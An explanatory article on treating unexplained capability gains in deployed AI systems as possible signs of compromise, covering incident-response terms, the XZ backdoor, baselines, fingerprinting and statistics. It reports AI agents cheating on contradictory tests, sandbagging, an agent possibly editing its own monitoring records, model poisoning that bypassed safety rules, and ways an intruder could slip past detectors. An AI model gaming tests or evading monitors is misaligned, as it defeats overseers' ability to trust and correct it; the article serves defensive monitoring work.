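# Treating unexplained capability gains in deployed AI systems as security signals

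## Security anomalies, baselines and compromised models

A deployed AI system is a model in use together with its instructions, tools, memory, safeguards and the software that serves it to users. Operators usually expect its performance to stay about the same from week to week unless somebody updates it. Sometimes the system improves and no known update explains why. For example, it may start to solve programming tasks that it used to fail. A security team might be suspicious where many operators would be pleased, because in computer security an unexplained change is a reason to look for an intruder, even when the change seems harmless. Whether an unexplained improvement in an AI system deserves the same suspicion depends on how security teams handle anomalies and on what "better" means for a system with many parts.

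### From a log entry to an incident

In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define an event as any observable occurrence on a computer, such as a login, a software installation or a failed request. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. Their definition of an incident comes from a US statute and is much narrower. An occurrence is an incident if it puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or computer systems in present or imminent danger without legal authority, or if it breaks or is about to break the law or the organisation's security rules.

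Most security events are not incidents, and security operations consist largely of sifting through them. Staff gather logs on a small number of servers and keep a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. Monitoring software compares new measurements with the baseline. According to Nelson and colleagues, there are generally so many events that organisations need software to filter them down to a subset that people can read. When a measurement departs from the baseline, the software raises an alert and may open a ticket for an analyst. The analyst then performs triage, a quick first check to decide whether the alert deserves an investigation. This includes checking whether other logs show the same thing and whether the pattern matches a known false positive. Somebody declares an incident only if the evidence meets criteria that the organisation set beforehand.

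An alert shows only that a measurement has changed, which is not enough to establish an incident. As Nelson and colleagues put it, "Anomalies may have benign or malicious foundations." A benign cause may be a faulty sensor, or an upgrade that nobody mentioned to the security team. Treating a capability gain as a security signal therefore means handling it as an alert, without accusing anyone.

Even that modest step fits the standard vocabulary awkwardly, because an adverse event needs a negative consequence and a system that does its job better has no visible one. A strict reading of the definition would exclude a capability gain before triage began. The monitoring advice from Nelson and colleagues is broader. They want organisations to watch for "deviations from expected activity" and for configurations that depart from a security baseline, and they don't require either to be a change for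 the worse. The procedure can therefore cover a gain, provided somebody keeps a baseline that could reveal one. NIST has also begun to adapt its general security framework to AI in a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Even a slight anomaly can reveal a serious compromise. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed a little wasted processor time and uncovered one of the most serious software compromises on record. It was in XZ Utils, a compression package present in most versions of the Linux operating system. Over about two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan had won the trust of the package's maintainer, and in February 2024 hid code in a new release. On affected machines, the code let the holder of a secret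 key run commands through OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

Unexpected processor use alerted Andres Freund to the XZ backdoor before the slow login that people often emphasize. In *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, andresfreund (2024) explained that he had been running small benchmarks and wanted the machine quiet. He saw login processes using a surprising amount of processor time on attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. A profiler traced the time to XZ's library, liblzma, but could not match it to any named function. He then remembered an odd warning some weeks earlier from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, after a package update. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences." Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*,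 timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the malicious library and 0.807 seconds with it.

No alert fired. Freund's baseline was his own sense of how much work a rejected login should take, and he used profiling for triage. He first suspected that the package had been compromised in Debian, the Linux distribution he was using, and only later established that the XZ project's own releases contained the malicious code. He sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team while he still thought the problem was specific to Debian, and later reported it to a mailing list for Linux distributors. He did not file a bug report with XZ, because someone inside the project appeared to be involved.

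The symptom also tended to disappear under inspection. When Freund first started the login server outside its usual launcher, the slowdown did not appear. On an older machine, the same command took about half a second under one set of conditions and about a hundredth of a second with a debugging setting switched on. The injected code checked for such settings, apparently to frustrate analysis. The developer behind the attack had also publicly explained away the Valgrind errors, discussing "fixes" for them on several mailing lists. The next release, 5.6.1, included attempts to work around the errors, so the change history also contained an innocent explanation for them.

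The XZ case supports investigating small unexplained changes, but it supports investigating unexplained *gains* only indirectly, because the backdoor made logins slower. The hidden code searched through tables of function names in memory, and the half-second delay was a side effect. It is also a single case, remembered because the investigation found a backdoor. Nobody counts the times engineers investigated a similar delay and found an ordinary bug.

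### What can change in a deployed system

Freund could trace his anomaly to one library, but an anomaly in an AI system could come from more places. In a NIST presentation on chatbots in companies, Vassilev shows the language model alongside an orchestration library, external applications that send email or perform calculations, and outside sources of documents and data. With safeguards and serving software included, a deployed system has six layers that somebody could change.

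| Layer | What it is | A change that could raise results |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | Somebody substitutes a newly trained version |
| Instructions | Standing text that accompanies every user's request | An edit adds a reminder to check each answer |
| Tools | Programs that the model can call, such as a browser or command line | A new permission opens up web search |
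| Memory | Stored notes and documents that the system consults | Solutions to earlier tasks accumulate |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusal rules that block some requests or answers | A filter stops running |
| Serving software | The code and machines that route requests and run the model | Requests go to a larger model |

Each of these changes could be routine maintenance or the work of an intruder, and the improvement would look much the same either way. A company that rents its model from a provider has an even harder time telling which it is, because it typically controls the instructions, tools and memory but cannot inspect the weights or the provider's serving software.

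### Ability, willingness and measured score

"The system got better" can mean that its ability, its willingness or its measured score increased. Ability is what a system can accomplish when it tries and the conditions suit it. Willingness is whether it tries, or complies at all. A measured score is the number a particular test produces, and it depends on ability, willingness and the test itself.

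*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), a survey of research problems, describes an early image generator whose users discovered, some time after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a reference to software for making video games) to a request markedly improved its pictures. The model had not changed; users had found better words for an ability it already had. If an operator had then put the phrase into the system's standing instructions, the deployed system would have improved while the model inside it stayed the same.

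Willingness can also shift a score. A model that refuses every question on some branch of chemistry scores zero there, and it will score higher once somebody removes the refusals, even though it has learned no chemistry. The same is true when a model stops sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. Cheating, which means passing by a method that the task does not permit or was not meant to allow, can raise a score with no change in ability or willingness.

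A capability gain is a rise in what a deployed system accomplishes on a fixed set of tasks. The gain is unexplained if it exceeds measurement noise and no recorded change accounts for it. The definition leaves open whether ability, willingness or something about the test produced the rise, because nobody knows this at the time of the alert. Whether a gain counts as unexplained also depends partly on the operator's records. Careless records will leave many gains unexplained, but even an operator with tidy records may accept a false explanation, as anyone who trusted XZ's change history would have done.

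### Poisoning, backdoors and tampering

Security investigators suspect that somebody has compromised the system, and an AI model can be compromised in ways that ordinary software cannot.

Data poisoning means planting examples in training or reference data to change how a model behaves. NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes an attacker who controls part of the training set by inserting or modifying samples. *AI Integrity*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator poisoned the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories, which gave users a way past its safety rules.

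A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that works correctly except when an intruder wears a specific item of jewellery, in which case it lets them in. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or altering the weights directly.

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's approved weights, instructions, code or serving route. It breaches what IAPS calls AI integrity, which means freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise behaviour.

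Tampering happens after approval, so investigators can compare the model against a baseline taken on the day of approval. Poisoned training data, however, may have compromised the model before anyone took the first measurement. In that case the compromise is part of the baseline, and no later comparison will show a change.

### Guidance that looks for decline

Published security advice already recommends that operators monitor a model's performance for signs of poisoning, but nearly always for a decline. *What is data poisoning?*, from the security company CrowdStrike, includes a table of symptoms whose first question is "Has the performance of the model inexplicably worsened over time?" The table has no row for unexplained improvement. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends that customers compare each new model with earlier versions on the same test data and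 look for unexpected changes, "especially degradations". *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, lists "degraded model performance" among the common risks. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, a 2026 guide for engineers, recommends monitoring deployed systems for "subtle performance drops".

The guides' advice to watch for falling scores makes sense against sabotage, and CrowdStrike assumes that most criminals poison data to make a model less accurate. But several of these sources also describe attacks that the advice would miss. CrowdStrike concedes that targeted poisoning does not degrade overall performance, and OWASP warns that a backdoor may leave behaviour unchanged until its trigger appears. IAPS divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which degrades a model's capabilities, and subversion, which embeds malicious behaviour in it.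 Neither is defined by improvement. The guides may have left out gains because attackers seldom have a motive to improve a victim's model, so advocates of watching for gains cannot assume that the omission was an oversight.

Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's national cyber security centre, and American, British and New Zealand agencies comes closest to offering a rule for gains. It suggests that a slow change in performance is more likely to come from data drift, where inputs gradually diverge from the training data, while a change that is "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" is more likely to come from an attacker. Taken literally, that includes a sudden gain, but the surrounding discussion is about degradation, and the agencies offer no cases or error rates. The rule also fits poorly with the "stealth attacks" that CrowdStrike describes, in which an adversary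 edits a dataset slowly to escape notice, and with authorised model changes, which can be as abrupt as any attack.

Some years before, Hendrycks and colleagues had discussed backdoors and "emergent hazardous capabilities" together as hidden model functionality, since a model can have either without its operators' knowledge. Their example of an emergent capability was arithmetic, which appeared in OpenAI's GPT-3 models as model size increased, although nobody had explicitly trained them in it. They urged large research groups to scan models for unobserved capabilities, and to implant hidden functions to test whether detection methods could find them. They also wanted anomaly detectors with few false alarms, to spare operators from alarm fatigue, and tools to help distinguish hazards from negligible nuisances.

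That supports monitoring both problems together, but does not yet justify treating one as evidence of the other. The jumps that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind arise mostly as developers train models or make them larger, whereas a deployed system with supposedly fixed weights is undergoing neither process. A jump in a deployed system is more surprising, but that alone does not point to an attacker.

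### The question in testable form

Evidence bears on a suspicion to the extent that it turns up more often when the suspicion is true. For an unexplained gain the relevant quantity is a ratio:

P(unexplained gain | compromised) ÷ P(unexplained gain | not compromised)

The likelihood ratio for an unexplained gain is the chance of seeing one in a compromised system over a fixed period, divided by the chance of seeing one in an uncompromised system over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 in 100 compromised systems show an unexplained gain in a given month and 2 in 100 uncompromised systems do. The ratio is 3, so seeing a gain triples the odds that the system is compromised. If both figures are 6 in 100, the ratio is 1 and the gain gives no information about compromise, however startling it looks. A ratio above 1 may still not justify a full investigation, since that also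 depends on how rare compromises are and on the consequences of false alarms.

A single ratio for "compromise" would hide most of what an investigator needs, because different kinds of compromise affect scores differently. An intruder who disables a safeguard may well raise scores on tasks the system used to refuse, while one who plants a well-made backdoor may leave every score unchanged. Cheating also needs a separate estimate, because a system can cheat without any outsider tampering with it. The ratio's denominator, which is how often unexplained gains occur in sound systems, also changes with record-keeping. Better records explain more of the ordinary gains, so unexplained gains become rarer in sound systems and therefore more informative.

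The gain must also appear early enough to be useful. Nelson and colleagues observe that signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, when the damage may also be much larger. Freund discovered the malicious versions of XZ while they were still mostly confined to pre-release editions of Linux. Noticing the same half-second delay a year later would have been far less useful. An operator who reruns a set of test tasks once a month may learn of a change up to a month after it happens, and only if it affects those tasks and appears under test conditions.

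## Choosing what to measure before anything changes

An operator can recognise a capability gain only by comparing the system with how it performed earlier. Earlier performance is hard to measure after the fact, because the provider may have retired the old version of a rented model, and the operator's own instructions and stored notes will have changed. The operator therefore has to decide what to record while nothing seems wrong, and that decision largely determines which gains anyone can detect later.

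### A fixed task panel

The most direct baseline is a fixed task panel, which is a private set of tasks that the operator reruns on a schedule, recording every pass and failure. A panel for a coding agent might hold fifty old bugs from the company's software, with automatic tests to check whether the agent has fixed each one. Because the panel measures what the system accomplishes on real work, it can show a capability gain directly, which the cheaper baselines cannot.

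Running a panel of benchmark tasks can be expensive. The *Claude Code* page on Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists the cost of running Anthropic's coding agent once through CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on reproducing published research. The cost ranged from about $66 with the model Claude Sonnet 4 to $332 with Claude Opus 4.1, which scored slightly lower. Small panels are also imprecise. The tracking service Marginlab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the daily pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to count as more than chance. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 results and 2.3 with 1,400.

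A panel needs to be private because models may have been trained on public tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a public set of 500 bug-fixing problems. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or word-for-word details of the problem, for at least some of them. If a provider swaps in a newly trained model, it could therefore score higher on a public panel without being better at programming.

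Private tasks can still be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some have hidden tests that require a detail the instructions never mention, so correct repairs fail. A system could start passing such a task just by learning the missing detail. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. Human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. It is better to look for these faults before an alert, because an operator who finds them afterward has to work out whether the system improved or the test was bad all along.

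Even a sound panel covers only what its tests check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review repairs that SWE-bench's automatic grader had accepted, and found that many were not good enough to merge. The choice of tasks matters just as much. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added in April 2026, that told the agent to keep its text short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. A panel can miss gains in the same way. If it contained only bug repairs, it would probably not reveal that the agent had become better at breaking into networks.

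A steady score can also hide a large change in behaviour. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Tasks that the system should fail

An operator can add tasks on which an honest system scores zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in two existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. In its simplest example, the agent is told to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A correct function therefore fails, and an agent can pass only by a shortcut, such as adding a line that returns the wrong answer for 7.

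The team altered the tests in two ways. The one-off version changed a single expected value. The conflicting version kept the original check and added another that contradicts it, so that no straightforward program satisfies both. A language model wrote the alterations, and some were harmless. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team therefore ran each altered test against the original human fix and against an empty change, and kept the test only if both failed. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. An operator who skips it may launch an investigation over a task that an honest agent could pass.

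The agents were told to follow the written instructions where the tests contradicted them, and not to edit the tests, so any pass broke the rules. The starting rate is well above zero for some models; GPT-5, for example, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. The useful baseline is therefore the system's own pass rate on the approval date. A later rise is not evidence of better programming, but suggests that the system has become more prone to cheating or has found more opportunities for it.

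The wording of the request and access to the tests have to stay fixed. On one of the sets, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The wording changes had no statistically significant effect on scores on the original, solvable tasks, so an ordinary panel would not have shown this large change in behaviour. Hiding the test files brought the rate close to zero. Zhong and colleagues recommend hidden or read-only tests as a safeguard, but for a baseline the operator should match the access the deployed agent has. Each attempt costs about as much as an ordinary coding task, and a couple of dozen tasks are enough to detect a large shift.

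A pass on a task that no system has solved yet, by contrast, may be genuine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and that two newer OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, then succeeded in every completed run. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". On SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

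Those jumps came from new models, which can't explain a gain in a deployed system whose model supposedly has not changed. In such a system, a first success on a long-failed task is still worth explaining, if the list includes a date and a count of failed attempts. The count matters because a system can fail repeatedly by chance at a task it is able to do some of the time. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

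An unexplained gain may come from information in the training data rather than from new ability or an intruder. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. It had apparently learned this from release notes in its training data.

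### Refusals and resource use

A baseline of refusal rates takes fewer resources to collect. The operator sends a fixed list of requests, including some the system should decline, and records the share it declines. Most replies are short, and the system needs no programming environment to produce them. A fall in the rate can reveal that a filter has stopped running, someone has edited the instructions or the provider has substituted another model.

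Refusal rates can fall without a gain in ability. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model past its safety rules, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator whose provider switched from Astra back to GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, would see refusals drop while the system became weaker. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it judges to be higher risk. The measurements should therefore come from the same account, preferably with the provider's agreement, since sending forbidden requests every week might change how the provider classifies the account. A refusal rate also does not show whether the answers are any good, or whether a secret phrase would make the system answer requests it normally refuses.

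Recording the time, tokens and tool calls used per solved task takes almost no extra effort once a panel is running. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge for text by the token. SigNoz's *Are Claude’s Models Actually Getting Better?* (2026) describes collecting such figures from Claude Code with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for gathering measurements from software.

Such figures can show how a system improved. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, and on April 7 it reversed the decision after complaints. An operator who took a baseline in late March might well have measured a gain in April even though the underlying model was the same. A rise in tokens per task would have pointed to the extra reasoning as the cause. A higher pass rate with far fewer tokens would be harder to explain, and could mean that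 the agent had found stored answers.

The average cost per correct answer can mislead. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, compare a system that answers 20% of requests correctly at one cent per request with another that answers 90% correctly at ten cents. The first costs 5 cents per correct answer and the second about 11, although most operators would prefer the second. They advise reporting cost per correct answer only alongside the completion rate. When a system begins to solve harder tasks, its average cost per solved task also rises, even if no individual task costs more, so costs should be compared task by task. Time is the least reliable of the three figures because it also depends on how busy the provider's machines are.

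### Fingerprints from log probabilities

Panels are too expensive to run every hour. DailyBench tested five language models on a benchmark four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports the closure and proposes a statistical fingerprint instead, which is a compact record of how a model tends to respond to fixed inputs, whether or not the responses are right.

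Their method uses token probabilities, which a language model computes anyway. Before producing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities along with the text. Almost any change to the model shifts these values slightly, even when the visible answer stays the same.

The procedure has five steps:

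1. Send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities.
2. Repeat the request several times. The numbers wobble even when nothing has changed, because the provider processes requests in varying batches and on different machines.
3. Average the log probability of each candidate token.
4. Do the same at a later date, and take the absolute difference between the old and new averages for each token.
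5. Average those differences into one number, S, and check whether it exceeds what the ordinary wobble would produce.

In symbols, with n candidate tokens, earlier averages a and later averages b:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

In the last step, Chauvin and colleagues pool the old and new responses, then repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate S. If the shuffles rarely produce a value as large as the original S, the model has probably changed.

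To compare this method with rival methods, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Some versions had a little extra training, and others had some weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The team scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

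| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two methods overlap, so price is a stronger reason than accuracy to choose log probabilities. Still, the method could often detect a single step of additional training, and did so far better than the quiz. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a popular technique that retrains a model through a small set of added weights and so changes it less. This weakness matters for security because an intruder could also use LoRA to alter a model cheaply.

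Chauvin and colleagues then used the method outside the laboratory. They queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer models to customers) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which customers might have expected to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of the providers contacted did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

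The 37 changes average 0.86 per endpoint per year, so an operator watching a single endpoint should expect about one such alert a year, most likely caused by routine maintenance. The flagging rule was deliberately strict and compared each day's responses with the previous day's. Someone who altered a model in small stages over several weeks might never have triggered it.

The method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the unusual one-letter requests and answer them with the old model.

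### Fingerprints from ordinary output

Much of the same team then removed the need for log probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Their method looks for border inputs, which are prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally returns the same first token every time, but on a border input it sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

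To find border inputs, the operator tries many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The operator then samples each of these prompts fifty times as a reference. Each later check needs only three new samples from each of five prompts. The method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only visible text scored 0.88 at $67. The method's coverage is limited because the team could find border inputs on only about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

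Eight of the 53 endpoints they monitored for 23 days changed and stayed changed. One change matches a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, to a newer model with about 14 billion. A customer who missed the notice could easily have seen a jump in performance without knowing why.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes a broader sample of 800 very short responses to a fixed set of prompts. It compares each new sample with a standing baseline and accumulates the evidence, which should make gradual change harder to miss. In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model version, a change of serving software and a switch to lower numerical precision at the next check. In December 2025 it flagged a change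 at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model set off an alert, so the alerts for that endpoint meant very little.

A fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether ability rose, fell or stayed the same. Swapping in a better model, damaging the old one and replacing a broken machine can all change the fingerprint, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to tell such causes apart. They suggest using fingerprints to decide when to run more expensive checks. Leshin and colleagues add that a change is worth following up even when scores stay the same, because the safety testing done on the old version may no longer apply to the new one.

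### Why user complaints are a poor substitute

An operator with thousands of users may not be able to rely on them to notice every change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account of three faults in the software and machines that serve Claude, which made its answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted some outputs. The third, in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

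Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults promptly. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the team identified them only after numerous complaints. The complaints were correct and useful, but they were also slow and hard to interpret. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, and the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately throttling the model, which the company denied. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on September 12 that it had found the causes.

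Much the same thing happened the following spring, after Anthropic changed Claude Code's default reasoning and later made two mistakes. By mid-April, Fortune (2026) was reporting on angry customers and the possible damage to Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but it writes that it could not easily distinguish them from ordinary feedback and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.

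Both episodes were losses, and a developer whose agent suddenly breaks working code has a reason to complain. One whose agent suddenly fixes more bugs will probably just keep working. If the routing fault had sent 16% of requests to a better model, users probably would not have reported it in similar numbers. Users do sometimes publicise improvements, as they did with the "Unreal Engine" trick for image generators, but other people could copy that trick. Nobody seems to have measured how often users report an unexplained gain. Until somebody does, operators should not treat silence from users as evidence that nothing has improved.

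### A monitoring plan for one coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its private software. It rents the model but controls the agent's instructions, tools and memory. The numbers in this plan are illustrative because no published standard sets them.

On the day it approves the agent, the company saves the model's version name, the reasoning setting, the instructions, the tool permissions and a copy of the memory. Engineers choose 70 old bugs and confirm for each that the original human repair passes the tests and the unrepaired code fails them. Fifty of the bugs form the panel, and the other twenty go into a sealed reserve that the agent does not attempt until there is an alert. The company needs the reserve because every run of the panel sends its tasks to the provider and may leave solutions in the agent's memory, which gradually makes the panel less private.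 The company then runs the panel seven times for a baseline of 350 results.

| Baseline | What the company runs | How often | What calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task panel | 50 private bugs, starting from the saved memory | Weekly, and after any fingerprint alert | A pass rate well above the starting range |
| Impossible tasks | 20 bugs with contradictory tests and the agent's normal file access | Weekly | More passes than on approval day |
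| Unsolved tasks | 10 real bugs that the agent has failed 20 times each | Monthly | Any pass |
| Refusals | 100 fixed requests from one account, half of them harmless | Weekly | A fall in refusals of the other half |
| Resource use | Time, tokens and tool calls, logged during every panel run | Weekly | A large shift on the same solved task |
| Fingerprint | Log probabilities if the provider returns them, otherwise border inputs | Hourly | A change that persists for a day |

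If each run of the panel costs about $87, as the CORE-Bench run with Claude Opus 4.5 did, weekly runs would cost roughly $4,500 a year. The fingerprint adds a few dollars at most. By Marginlab's thresholds, one weekly run could detect a jump of about 14 points, but detecting a gain of 5 points would take about seven weeks of pooled results. Daily runs would cut that to a week but raise the annual cost to more than $31,000.

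Every panel run should use the same build of the agent that the company's developers use. In the spring of 2026, an internal experiment and an unrelated display change helped hide one of the Claude Code bugs from Anthropic's engineers, and Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version. Only the fingerprint should bypass this build. It goes straight to the rented model, so it won't detect edits to the company's own instructions, tools or memory. If the panel improves while the fingerprint stays the same, those are the first places to look.

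The company also needs a rule for replacing baselines. The monitor built by Leshin and colleagues adopts the newest fingerprint as its baseline after each detected change. This is convenient for tracking reliability but risky for security, because an intruder's version of the model would become the baseline within hours. The company should keep the old baseline until a named person has explained and approved the change. It should also store the records on a system the coding agent cannot write to, since an agent with access to the company's code may otherwise be able to edit the results.

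## Telling a real gain from noise

An AI system can score differently on the same tasks from one day to the next even if nobody has changed it. Suppose an operator tests a system twice on the same 400 tasks. It passes 248 (62%) on the day of approval and 272 (68%) a month later, and no recorded change explains the rise. The operator first has to work out whether an unchanged system could easily have gained six percentage points by luck.

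### Comparing totals and comparing tasks

The simplest calculation treats the two runs as independent samples, as if each had used its own 400 tasks. It divides the difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.034

z = 0.06 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 1.8

Researchers usually want a z of at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a difference that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. A z of 1.8 is therefore weak evidence of a gain.

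But both runs used the same tasks, and the totals ignore this. Suppose the system passed 228 tasks both times and failed 108 both times. It newly solved 44 and newly failed 20. If nothing has changed, a task that switches is as likely to switch one way as the other, so the 64 switches should divide roughly like 64 coin tosses. A split of 44 to 20 is unusually lopsided:

z = (44 − 20) ÷ √(44 + 20) = 24 ÷ 8 = 3.0

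Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 0.3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends it for comparing pass-or-fail results on the same tasks.

Pairing helps because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks tend to pass in both runs and hard ones tend to fail in both, so the two sets of results rise and fall together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reason in one line, where A and B are the results of the two runs on a single task:

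variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance between the two sets of results, which in this example removes about two-thirds of the variance. If the two sets had been unrelated, about 183 tasks would have switched instead of 64, and the same net gain of 24 tasks would have given a z of 1.8, as in the unpaired calculation.

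A paired comparison works only if the tasks are the same. Jarmak abandoned a planned one after a review found that one system would receive an altered copy of the code under the same task name. An operator therefore has to keep the software versions, time limits, tool permissions and saved memory identical between runs.

### How much agents vary from run to run

Even a z of 3.0 from one pair of runs can mislead. The coin-toss argument holds only if tasks switch independently, but a slow server might make dozens of attempts time out on the same day. One pair of runs is also not enough to tell which of the 44 newly solved tasks became easier, since the system may already have been solving some of them half the time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

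Jarmak describes a small comparison in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared. Most of the initial lead came from one unusually low score.

The largest study of this variation is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It tested three models in two agent programs, with two randomness settings for each model, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across ten runs with the same setup, the best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points, so two runs chosen at random would typically differ by about 2 points. A rise of two or three points would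 therefore not be unusual, but a six-point rise would be.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not remove the variation. One combination still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the test environment and to the same batching and hardware effects that make log probabilities vary. A tiny difference can then change the outcome. In two runs on the same programming task, the model produced 93 identical tokens before its wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

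Lowering the sampling temperature just to make test results less variable is a mistake if customers use another setting. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so testing at zero would have measured a much weaker system.

Test environments can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems, and left out the other 23. If an operator instead counted such tasks as failures and later repaired the test machines, the agent's score could rise by up to 4.6 points without any change in the agent.

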